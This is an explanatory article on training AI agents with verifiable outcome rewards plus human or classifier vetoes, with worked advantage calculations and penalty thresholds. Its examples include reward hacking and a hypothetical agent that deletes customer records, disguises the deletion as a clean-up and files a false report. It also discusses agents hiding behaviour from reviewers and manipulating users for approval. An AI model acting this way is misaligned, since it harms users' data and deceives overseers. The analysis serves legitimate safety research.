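# Training AI on outcome rewards with human or classifier vetoes for harm

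## What does it mean to reward outcomes and veto harms?

Outcome reward with vetoes is a way of training AI systems with two kinds of feedback. An automatic check looks at the result of a task and rewards success. Separately, a person or a classifier looks for harm and falsehood, and can reject but not reward. The approach is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial, error and reward. It matters most for large language models that write code or operate computers, because a program can often check whether such a task got done but can't detect much of what happened along the way.

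### Reinforcement learning on a language model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic training loop with an example that doesn't involve language: a thermostat. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Over many episodes, its switching rule shifts towards whatever earns more reward. That rule, which determines the choice of action in each situation, is called the policy.

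With a language model, the policy is the model. Training begins with a task written as a prompt. The model generates an attempt one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. If the model is working as an agent, some of those tokens form commands, which a computer runs, returning the results as new text for the model to read. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and its sequence of actions is the path. When the rollout ends, it receives a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable, and the cycle repeats with new attempts.

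The reward is just a number, with no explanation. In the usual set-up for language models, it applies to the whole response rather than to each word or command separately. So what the model learns depends heavily on where the number comes from.

### From human preferences to checkable results

Human preference was the first reward that worked at scale. In the method OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, people compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. OpenAI used those comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts by Lambert's account, to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The reward model then scored the language model's attempts on another 31,000 prompts. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

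A reward model only approximates what people want. If training optimizes against it for long enough, the policy learns to produce answers that score well but are not good, which researchers call over-optimization. The standard precaution is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model.

The second answer is to check the result directly. A mathematics problem may have a known solution, and a piece of code either passes or fails its unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. The program or procedure that checks the result is the verifier, and its score is the outcome reward, written O. This reward depends only on the final result, so it might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Lambert and his colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in their 2024 work on the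 open model Tülu 3. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes it as the de facto method wherever there is a ground truth to check against.

Outcome rewards are popular because a test suite can grade thousands of rollouts without anyone reading them, and because a correctness check stands up to long training better than a model of people's taste does. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the drift penalty as their runs grew longer, partly because the reward had become less prone to over-optimization. The compute used for reinforcement learning has also grown. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in January 2025, took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. By 2026, a single experiment in research on scaling these methods could take between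 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. Reasoning models have also developed into coding agents, and several recent recipes train a set of specialist models, each with heavy reinforcement learning in its own field, before merging their skills into one model. Kimi K3 used nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten.

Some tasks, though, have no answer that can be checked. Bhaskar and colleagues found that reasoning skills learned on checkable problems carry over poorly to tasks like writing essay outlines or meal plans. On tests of chat and creative writing, models trained on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower than models that also reasoned at length but were rewarded based on human preferences. Developers therefore tend to use both kinds of reward. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combined checkable rewards for reasoning problems with rewards from preference models for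 everything else.

The check also provides limited information. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a pass-or-fail verifier reduces feedback to one bit, and that a solution can pass the check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. *TritonRL* (2025) gives an example from low-level programming for graphics chips, where models that were supposed to write custom routines passed the tests by calling ready-made ones. This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend and would reject.

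### The veto

A veto is a yes-or-no judgement that an output or action is unacceptable, regardless of its quality. The variable V equals 1 if the reviewer issues a veto and 0 otherwise. The reviewer can be a person or a classifier that has learned from human judgements or written rules.

The difference from a quality score is larger than it may look. Suppose a model produces three working programs, one elegant, one clumsy and one far too long. A human scoring quality might give them 9, 6 and 4, and training would then push the policy towards elegance as that person understands it. A reviewer with a veto gives all three the same zero. The veto does not rank acceptable outputs, so the reviewer's taste has no way into the training. (It may get in through the decision about what counts as unacceptable, which is a narrower door.)

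The standard reward model for human preferences turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 1, for instance, corresponds to about 73%. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions. The scale therefore has no fixed point below which an answer is unacceptable. It can rank a harmful answer below a harmless one and above a worse one, but it can't show which of them to rule out. A veto sets that cutoff, but it doesn't rank the answers on either side.

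*Trial without Error* (2017) tested an early version of this idea. A human overseer watched a learning agent play video games such as Space Invaders and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The overseer's decisions defined what counted as catastrophic, so nobody had to write a definition beforehand. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action, to teach it to avoid such actions. For comparison, the researchers trained another agent that received the penalties but was never blocked. That agent could never reach zero catastrophes, because it had to cause some to learn that they brought a penalty.

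The same limit applies to any veto that arrives after the rollout ends. Such a veto can still teach the model, but it comes too late to stop the action. This may not matter much in a sealed-off copy of a computer system, but it clearly does with live data.

Reviewers also let through some harmful or false outputs and actions, which are called misses. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the reviewer vetoes a given kind of violation. A reviewer who catches nine in ten data deletions has a d of 0.9 for deletions, but might have a much lower d for a false sentence buried in a long report. V = 0 can therefore mean either that there was no violation or that the reviewer missed one.

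### A coding agent and four rollouts

For example, a coding agent might be asked to repair a company's billing program, which crashes every night. The agent works on a copy of the system, where it can read and change the code, run commands and query the customer database. At the end, it writes a short report. Hidden tests then run the billing program on the database as the agent left it. If they pass, O is 1. A reviewer then vetoes the rollout if the agent deleted data, edited the visible tests that came with the code, or lied in its report.

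The cause of the crash is a faulty date function, which fails on forty old customer records. Four rollouts might go like this:

| Rollout | What the agent does | O | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | Corrects the date function and reports the change | 1 | 0 |
| Honest failure | Tries two repairs, neither of which works, and reports that the program still crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoed success | Deletes the forty records, so that the program runs; the reviewer finds the deletion in the command log | 1 | 1 |
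| Missed violation | Deletes the forty records in a script labelled as a clean-up of temporary files, and reports a repair to the date function; the reviewer believes the report | 1 | 0 |

The honest success and the missed violation have the same entries in the last two columns. An algorithm that receives only O and V cannot tell them apart, so anything it does to make the first more likely also makes the second more likely. In the honest failure, the AI broke no rule and described its result correctly, but it gets zero reward because the outcome reward is given only for working software and a veto can only subtract. The designers choose the penalty weight λ, which sets how much a veto subtracts.

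### Neighbouring designs

Several other arrangements put people or classifiers in similar positions, and it is easy to mistake them for this one.

When humans score the full quality of each answer, as in RLHF, their judgement decides what counts as success. In the billing example, they would have to judge how good the repair is. With an outcome reward, the tests determine whether the repair succeeded, so the reviewer doesn't need to know how to fix a date function, only that the agent should not delete customers.

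Scoring each reasoning step is a finer-grained method, usually called process supervision. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on an open mathematics model, describes using a second model to grade every step of a solution. Each step received credit for its own grade and the grades of later steps. Human graders can also do this, but more slowly. A reviewer with a veto may read every step too, but gives no credit for a promising approach, so all harmless routes to the same result earn the same reward.

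A filter that acts only after deployment might stop the agent's delete command before it runs. But unless the filter's decisions are used in training, the model's parameters stay the same, and so does its tendency to issue the command. The distinction between a filter and a reviewer depends more on use than on technology, so a filter becomes a reviewer once a company collects the blocked commands and trains the model on them.

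### Scoring a rollout against its group

How far a reward moves the policy depends on what the algorithm compares it with. In group-relative training, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the comparison is with other attempts at the same task. The policy produces a group of rollouts from one prompt (64 in that work), and each rollout's reward r becomes an advantage A:

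A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. When the reward applies only to the outcome, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so a command that deleted data shares in the credit for a passing test. If all the rollouts pass, or all of them fail, there is nothing to compare and the policy learns nothing from that task, which is why, according to Lambert, many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Rare successes weigh heavily. With rewards of 1 and 0 and one pass among sixteen rollouts, the pass has an advantage of about 3.87 and each failure about −0.26. (Some variants leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.)

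Suppose the four billing rollouts make up one group, though real groups are far larger. With outcome rewards alone, they score 1, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the three passing rollouts each get an advantage of roughly 0.58. The honest failure gets −1.73 and is the only rollout that training discourages. If a veto cancels the reward for the deletion that the reviewer saw, the scores become 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages become 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training now discourages that deletion as much as it does the honest failure. It also reinforces the deletion that the reviewer missed more strongly than before, with an advantage of 1 instead of 0.58, because the veto lowered the group's mean.

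## Why separate the reward for ability from the signal for safety?

In the billing example, the missed deletion came out of training more strongly reinforced than before. Developers who split the feedback accept that risk because an automatic check can grade far more work than people can, and because people may be able to guard against harm without judging quality. Written out as an argument, the case has four premises:

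1. A program can often check a result even when people cannot judge the quality of the work behind it.
2. People can recognise serious harm in work that they could not have ranked.
3. The two signals are separable, so rewarding outcomes does not create new kinds of harm.
4. Misses are rare, and they stay rare as training goes on.

If all four are true, the outcome reward can make the policy more capable while the veto keeps it within bounds.

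### Checking results that nobody could grade

The best support for the first premise is the progress of reasoning models in mathematics and programming. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human grading gets more expensive as reasoning gets longer. On problems near the limit of expert ability, graders may need a model's help just to find the errors.

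A proof checker is the clearest case. It accepts a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It would be as reliable on a ten-thousand-line proof that depends on an idea no mathematician has grasped as it is on a one-page proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, but that takes much less reading than the proof would.

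A laboratory's ten-year research strategy takes ten years to produce a result, which also depends on much besides the strategy, while training needs thousands of graded attempts. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) say that collecting outcomes for such tasks, including policy decisions and forecasts over several decades, ranges from expensive to impossible. A developer could reward something quicker to obtain, such as experts' opinion of the plan after an hour's reading, but then people would be judging quality again.

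One reply is to use the design only where a program can check the result. The forum post *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* proposes a related limit. It recommends training AI systems on "simpler" behaviours that unaided people feel competent to assess, and not trying to build, say, an AI chief executive. The first commenter objected that limiting tasks does not limit ability. The commenter argued that if developers keep building smarter systems and train them only on signals from the world, those systems will get better at predicting and manipulating whatever the signals measure. With the restriction, the first premise holds, but the resulting system may still be unsafe.

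### Recognising harm without ranking the work

The second premise holds best for a destructive command, such as deleting the billing records, which takes up a single line of the log. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may make fewer errors as the harm gets more severe, so they would miss only inconsequential harms. They consider this plausible but are far from confident in it.

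A subtly biased report is much harder to veto. Suppose an agent compares three suppliers and favours one of them. Every figure is correct, but the report puts the favoured supplier's delays in a footnote and spends a page on its rivals' delays. No single sentence deserves a veto. A reviewer has to know roughly what a fair comparison would look like to see the slant, and the veto was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their scheme, where a check for untrue claims could pass statements that are true but misleading. It could also pass a series of individually harmless errors that add up to harm.

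Long rollouts make this worse. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike classed "did a human get harmed" as a fuzzy question when it is asked about a long sequence of an agent's actions, like the question of whether a statement is true. He thinks people can answer such questions for now but eventually won't be able to.

One reply is to give reviewers AI assistants. *Quick thoughts* warns that this can become circular, since the system is safe only if the assistant was. It suggests asking for two judgements, one from unaided people and one from people with AI help, and deploying a system only if both groups judge it safe.

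Another reply is to veto anything the reviewer doesn't understand. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, described the problem with this in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. If an AI system defends a particle accelerator design with a physics argument that people can't follow, they can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of what the system could do. Refusing would also lose the main attraction of outcome rewards, which is that they can teach methods people would not have thought of.

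The first two premises determine where the design applies. Before training, a developer can check whether a program can grade a task and whether the task's worst harms would be visible, and can leave the task out if either answer is no. Most of the argument depends on the other two premises, which are claims about what training will do to the policy, and that is much harder to know in advance.

### When breaking a rule helps

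A simplified model shows why separability matters. Suppose that training works in rounds. Each round keeps the rollouts that passed the check and escaped a veto, and the policy learns to reproduce them in the same proportions. Let p_v be the pass rate of rollouts that contain a certain violation, and p_h the pass rate of rollouts that don't. If the reviewer never vetoes an innocent rollout, each round multiplies the odds of the violation by:

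(1 − d) × p_v / p_h

A rule that the agent must keep customers' names out of its code comments is an outcome-neutral constraint, because breaking it does not help the tests pass. The two pass rates are therefore equal, and the fraction is 1. Any reviewer who catches some of the violations will then make them rarer with every round, and the third premise holds for such a rule.

Deleting the faulty records helps the tests pass. Suppose 80% of rollouts with a deletion pass, compared with 20% of the others. Rollouts with a deletion are then four times as likely to pass, so the reviewer has to catch more than 75% of deletions to stop them from spreading. If deletions start in 2% of rollouts and the reviewer catches 90% of them, they fall to about 0.8% after one round. If the reviewer catches only 50%, the odds of a deletion double each round, and after ten rounds about 95% of rollouts contain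 one, assuming the pass rates don't change.

Harder tasks require better reviewers. If honest attempts pass only 2% of the time, the fraction is 40 and the reviewer has to catch more than 97.5% of deletions. Lambert describes keeping only problems that the starting model solves at least 20% of the time, which limits this effect. If those solutions are honest, the fraction cannot exceed 5.

The list of violations is fixed in the model, whereas a real policy tries new things. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that a measurable objective never fully distinguishes things that seem good from things that are good. As systems get more capable, they expect training to find the easiest ways to raise the measurement, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

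David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, come closest to defending this division publicly. Their 2025 preprint on what they call the era of experience proposes that agents learn mainly from signals in the world, such as exam results for an agent that teaches Spanish. Users' reports of how satisfied they were would correct the choice of signals, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of automatic learning. The division of labour is similar to that in a veto scheme, but the feedback changes which signals make up the reward, whereas a veto subtracts from it.

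Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, rejects the plan. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. If the user's approval also counts, the agent could get a higher reward by manipulating or forcing the user into approving. He argues that adding a prohibition just moves the agent to the nearest strategy that nobody has prohibited. Choosing between many rewards does not help if each one leads to dangerous behavior.

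Developers can watch what an agent does and correct it, and Byrnes agrees that this works today. In the comments, he predicted that AI companies would soon train their models out of flagrant lying and cheating, since feedback on those is as easy to get as feedback on mathematics. He objects that later agents could foresee the correction and hide the behavior that would trigger it. That part of his case rests on reasoning about how such agents would plan, so it does not show that separability fails for current models.

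### Supervising the process instead

If success and harm can't be separated, developers could reward good methods instead of good results. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case for Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They describe a spectrum from training that optimises the whole system for its final result to training in which people break the task into steps they understand and supervise each one. To find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, for example, a system would search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias and summarise the rest, and people could give feedback on each stage. They wouldn't have to wait for a patient's health to improve, and the system would have no outcome measure to game.

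In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that feedback on each step produced significantly better performance on mathematics problems, even when judged by the final answers. The safer method also seemed more capable at that point.

Readers of Stuhlmüller and Byun's post were less sure it would last. One pointed out that a team with a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimize it for the final result anyway. Another doubted that processes stay easier to understand as they grow. This reader thought the failures of a system optimized for a known outcome might be easier to predict than those of thousands of lines of human-written code, so people might better use their limited time to specify the outcome. There is also a safety argument for rewarding outcomes. When graders score a model's written reasoning, training favours reasoning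 that graders like, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence of what the model is doing.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected developers to be drawn towards training on outcomes, because systems trained end to end had already outperformed structured systems for vision and language. The spread of verifiable rewards since 2024 has confirmed their prediction. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from process feedback, under standard assumptions about how well the data covers the possible behaviours. This weakens one technical reason for preferring process feedback. But the theorem concerns how much data learning needs, and a policy can learn efficiently from an outcome reward that rewards deletions.

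A veto on actions falls between outcome-based and process-based supervision, because the reviewer checks the AI's actions but doesn't reward them. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes describes process-based supervision itself as a way to avoid accidentally reinforcing directly dangerous behaviour, not as a complete solution to safety.

### How much a miss costs

No reviewer catches everything, so the fourth premise depends on how much damage the missed cases can do. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the system starts to behave badly, retraining changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions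 can do irreversible harm.

His formal definition uses three quantities. ρ is the most that any single decision can change the expected value of the future, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. k is the delay, in decisions, before training catches up with new data. T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, within the order of:

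ρ × k × √T

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If ρ and k are both 1 and we ignore constants, the total loss is 100 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision. After a million decisions it is 1,000, or 0.001 per decision.

Christiano assumes a perfect objective when he argues that retraining can achieve this, but a reviewer who misses violations doesn't provide one. Buhl and colleagues add a second term for an imperfect signal, ρ × ε′ × T, where ε′ is the share of cases the system still gets wrong after training has converged. If ε′ is 1%, this term also equals 100 after 10,000 decisions, but after a million it is 10,000, ten times the first term. Retraining with the same reviewer won't remove this second term, because a missed violation enters the new data with V = 0, as an example of acceptable work.

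The billing agent's setting is low-stakes while it works on a sealed copy of the database. If the reviewer misses a deletion there, a backup can restore the data, and even if someone discovers the deletion a week later, retraining can still discourage the next one. If the agent worked on the only live copy, a reviewer with a d of 0.99 would still let through one deletion in a hundred, and a single deletion would be enough to lose the data.

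Developers can also lower the stakes. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI research agent in an offline data centre. It works for perhaps twelve hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the whole centre. Their safety argument depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% are bad, each run contains ten bad actions, which would be tolerable if sabotage took a hundred but not if it took five. Because nobody knows where the blind spots are, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses every uncaught error to do as much damage as possible. They don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

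Low-stakes decisions can still be dangerous. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand, and a biased supplier report could be one of them.

The premise also requires misses to stay rare. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a controller that makes an agent more cautious after each observed failure and relaxes after safe actions. The controller provably holds the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes to a chosen level, even in adversarial conditions, provided that the most cautious settings eliminate harm. This is a low-stakes guarantee because it concerns a long-run rate. It also relies on observed losses, so unnoticed harm cannot make the controller more cautious.

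Training can also change d, because d describes a reviewer facing a particular policy, and training changes that policy. A reviewer might catch nearly every harmful deletion at the start, but far fewer once the agent has learned to label deletions as a clean-up of temporary files. Yang and colleagues describe the general risk that policies and evaluators adapt to each other while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

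### Evidence that would settle it

To test separability, researchers could train copies of one policy with and without the outcome reward, at several difficulty levels, and look for violations that the starting model never committed. If new violations appeared only in the copies trained on outcomes, the third premise would be false for those tasks. Researchers could also compare the pass rates of rollouts with and without each known violation, which would show how high d has to be.

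Auditors could test whether misses stay rare by examining a random sample of the rollouts that passed review, at several points in training, and spending much more time on each than the reviewer did. Planting known violations takes less work, but it measures d only for harms that someone has already thought of. Counting vetoes can't replace either test, because the count falls whether the policy stops breaking the rules or gets better at hiding violations.

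## How is a veto built into the reward?

A veto carries one bit of information, and the developer decides how the training algorithm uses it. There are five main options. The developer can block a vetoed action before it runs, drop the whole rollout from the training data, cancel the reward (a gate), or subtract from the reward (a penalty). The developer can also limit how often violations may occur and adjust the penalty during training to meet that limit (a constraint).

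How the veto is built into the reward affects how good the reviewer has to be. Suppose an agent can either do a task honestly and pass the check with probability p, or take a shortcut that breaks a rule and pass with probability q. The examples use p = 0.2 and q = 0.9. The reviewer vetoes a shortcut with probability d, whether or not the shortcut passes the check. For now, we assume the reviewer never vetoes honest work.

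### Blocking actions and dropping rollouts

Blocking applies to a single action. When the agent proposes an action a, the computer runs:

a, if V = 0; a harmless substitute, if V = 1

The substitute can be as simple as an error message. This is the only option that prevents the harm itself, so it suits a live database. But it may not teach the agent to stop trying. Suppose that after a block the agent carries on and does the task honestly. If it always tries the shortcut first, its expected reward is:

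(1 − d)q + dp

This is more than p whenever d is below 1. If the reviewer catches 90% of shortcuts, an agent that tries the shortcut first earns 0.27 on average, compared with 0.20 for one that works honestly from the start. A blocked attempt doesn't reduce the reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid one. Group-relative training even reinforces the blocked command along with the agent's other actions if the agent later succeeds.

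A penalty for each blocked attempt, like the one in *Trial without Error*, fixes this. With a penalty of λ, trying the shortcut first increases expected reward only when d is below (q − p)/(q − p + λ), which is 0.41 for λ = 1.

Dropping removes whole rollouts, so the policy trains only on those with V = 0. The effect depends on the algorithm. If the policy learns only by imitating its successful rollouts, failures are already excluded from the data, so dropping a vetoed success has the same effect as counting it as a failure.

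Group-relative training includes failed rollouts in the data because it scores the successes relative to them. Suppose four rollouts have O = (1, 1, 0, 0), and the reviewer vetoes only the first. Dropping it leaves rewards of 1, 0 and 0, with advantages of about 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Training then discourages the two unvetoed failures but not the vetoed rollout.

Only the shortcuts that the reviewer misses stay in the data. They pass 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass 20%, so these shortcuts get a positive advantage on average. A better reviewer misses fewer of them, which slows the spread of the shortcut, but only a perfect reviewer stops it.

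### Gates and penalties

A gate pays for success only if the reviewer does not object:

R = O(1 − V)

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, study the same form of reward for tasks with many checks, such as a program with many unit tests. Their "all-pass" reward multiplies the results of the checks, so it is 1 only if every check passes. They contrast it with a weighted sum, which has to specify how much success on one check makes up for failure on another. A penalty is a weighted sum of this kind:

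R = O − λV

The penalty weight λ sets how many successes one violation cancels out. With λ = 1, a violation cancels out one success. The table shows how different rules affect the group of four rollouts.

| Rule | Rewards | Advantage of the vetoed success | Advantage of the honest success | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, or penalty with λ = 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
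| Penalty with λ = 2 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Penalty with λ = 10 | −9, 1, 0, 0 | −1.72 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

As in the billing example, the gate gives a vetoed success the same score as an honest failure, and so does the penalty with λ = 1. With λ = 2, the vetoed success scores lower than the honest failures. The honest failures' scores then equal the group's average, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them.

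Yamashita and colleagues propose avoiding weights such as λ by ranking one response above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. Applied to O and V, this rule would put the honest success first, but it couldn't rank the vetoed success against the honest failure, because each passes a check that the other fails. Leaving two such responses unranked seems sensible if the checks are equally important unit tests. But a developer who vetoes deletions presumably wants a vetoed success to rank below an honest failure, and can get that ranking by setting λ above 1.

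The gate and the penalty with λ = 1 differ when every rollout fails. Suppose the reviewer vetoes the first of four failed rollouts. The gate gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the policy learns nothing. The penalty gives −1, 0, 0 and 0, with advantages of −1.73 for the vetoed rollout and 0.58 for each of the others.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain this through the variance of rewards within a group. For a penalty, their formula becomes:

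Var(R) = Var(O) + λ²Var(V) − 2λCov(O, V)

If every rollout fails, Var(O) and the covariance are zero, but λ²Var(V) remains as long as some rollouts break the rule and others don't. Such groups are common early in training on hard tasks. Losing the outcome signal can slow training. In a program-writing exercise with a large search space, Yamashita and colleagues found that training on the all-pass reward did not reach a 90% chance of a fully correct program within 512,000 attempts, while their ranking method reached it in about 100,000.

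A penalty can apply to only part of a rollout. Li and Shi use a program that checks each action against fixed rules and penalizes the tokens of the offending action. For the billing agent, this would make the delete command less likely without penalizing the reasoning that found the faulty date function. The method requires a reviewer that can identify which action was wrong.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, that training directly penalizes a bad output only when the policy happens to produce it, so corrections become rarer as bad outputs do. In a toy experiment, they had a small language model complete the phrase "This man is a" and calculated its exact probability of using words from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly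 at first but then made little progress. It fell much further, with almost no change in average reward, when the researchers trained a second model to search for bad outputs and lowered the probability of those outputs directly. This method takes roughly twice the computation per training step.

### When a violation pays

Under the gate, an agent that takes the shortcut earns (1 − d)q on average, because it gets paid only when it passes and escapes the veto. An honest agent earns p. The shortcut therefore pays when d is below (q − p)/q, or 0.78 in the example. (For the billing agent, whose pass rates were 80% with a deletion and 20% without, the same formula gives the 75% threshold.)

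A developer can make the gate stricter by adding a penalty, so that a vetoed rollout loses its outcome reward and λ as well:

R = O(1 − V) − λV

The shortcut now earns (1 − d)q − dλ, which is the same as q − d(q + λ). It beats honest work when:

d < (q − p)/(q + λ)

When λ = 0, the threshold is 0.78, the same as the gate's. When λ = 1, it drops to 0.37, so a reviewer who catches two in five shortcuts is good enough.

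If the task is impossible to do honestly, p is 0 and the thresholds rise to 1.00 and 0.47. The gate then deters the shortcut only if the reviewer catches it every time, because honest work earns nothing, so the agent loses nothing by trying the shortcut. A mistake in a hidden test can make an ordinary task impossible.

Under the plain penalty, R = O − λV, a vetoed success still gets its reward of 1, minus λ. The shortcut's expected reward is q − dλ, which is higher than p when d is below (q − p)/λ. If λ is less than 0.7 in the example, the shortcut is the better-rewarded option even when the reviewer catches it every time. *SafeDojo* (2026) makes a similar objection to fixed penalties in robot training, warning that training can go on favouring high-reward behaviour that breaks the safety limit.

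| Construction | The shortcut pays when d is below | Hard task (p = 0.2) | Impossible task (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking, after which the agent carries on | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dropping, in group-relative training | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gate | (q − p)/q | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | (q − p)/λ | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | (q − p)/λ | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Gate and penalty, λ = 1 | (q − p)/(q + λ) | 0.37 | 0.47 |

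These thresholds apply to one kind of violation at a time. Because d varies between kinds, the same λ may deter deletions but not misleading reports.

### The cost of false alarms and heavy penalties

The formula seems to suggest making λ as large as possible. But real reviewers sometimes veto innocent work. Let f be the chance of such a false alarm. Under the gate with a penalty, honest work then earns:

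(1 − f)p − fλ

The agent can also do nothing, which earns 0 and presumably never gets vetoed. Honest work has a higher expected reward than doing nothing only when λ is below p(1 − f)/f. If the reviewer wrongly vetoes 10% of honest attempts, the limit is 1.8 for a task with p = 0.2, so a λ of 2 would teach the agent not to try. For a harder task with p = 0.02, the limit is 0.18.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent because they reduce the reward for honesty. With λ = 1, a 10% false alarm rate raises the detection probability needed to deter the shortcut from 0.37 to 0.43.

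Li and Shi call the result of a badly designed penalty an inaction trap. When they trained agents with a penalty and no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run. The all-fail group above shows a possible cause. Each rollout that avoided the veto got an advantage of 0.58, and a rollout in which the agent did nothing would have got the same.

Heavy penalties can weaken learning about the task even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. In the group with O = (1, 1, 0, 0), the honest success has an advantage 2.31 points higher than the honest failures when λ is 1, but only 0.25 points higher when λ is 10. The single vetoed rollout widens the spread of rewards so much that honest successes and failures receive nearly the same advantage. The policy then learns to avoid vetoes but learns little about repairing software.

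*CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, warns that large penalty weights can make updates noisier and policies too cautious. Zhao and colleagues also report that penalizing bad outputs more heavily usually lowers average performance.

Only a narrow range of penalty weights may work. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot ignored the boundary. With a penalty of 5, it stopped learning to earn the reward.

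### Setting a limit instead of a price

A developer may find it easier to say how many violations are acceptable than what each one should cost. A constraint takes that number as its input:

maximise E[O] while keeping E[V] ≤ ε

Here E[O] is the expected outcome reward, E[V] is the expected rate of vetoes, and ε is the limit, such as 1% of rollouts. The usual way to solve this is to combine the two goals into one expression, called a Lagrangian:

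E[O] − λ(E[V] − ε)

The policy tries to increase this expression, while a second rule adjusts λ after each batch of rollouts:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(observed veto rate − ε))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. If η is 0.5, the limit is 1% and the reviewer vetoes 9% of a batch, λ rises by 0.04. λ keeps rising until the veto rate falls to the limit, and it falls if the rate drops below the limit. The developer no longer has to guess the right penalty, and if a task gives the agent no incentive to commit violations, the penalty can fall to zero.

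The limit applies to an average, however. If one task in a hundred is impossible, a policy could take the shortcut on every one of those tasks and still stay within a 1% limit.

The theory behind this predates language models. A Markov decision process is a standard way to describe a decision problem by listing the possible states, the actions available, the chances of moving from one state to another and the reward for each move. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name, adds one or more costs, each with a limit on its expected total. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the framework to text by treating each token as an action.

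For a small problem with known probabilities, a standard method called linear programming finds the best policy within the limits. That doesn't work for a neural network controlling a robot, so Achiam and colleagues designed an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. At each step, it searches for the largest gain in reward among policies close to the current one with predicted costs within the limits.

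Earlier methods could satisfy the limits by the end of training, but Achiam and colleagues wanted to satisfy them, at least approximately, throughout. They proved that a step can exceed a limit by at most:

√(2δ) × γ × A / (1 − γ)²

In this formula, δ is the largest allowed change in the policy, γ is the discount applied to future costs, and A measures how much the new policy's actions can change the expected cost in any one state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 times A, so the guarantee can be very loose. In the paper's experiments on simulated robots, though, the algorithm enforced the constraints.

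### Safe RLHF

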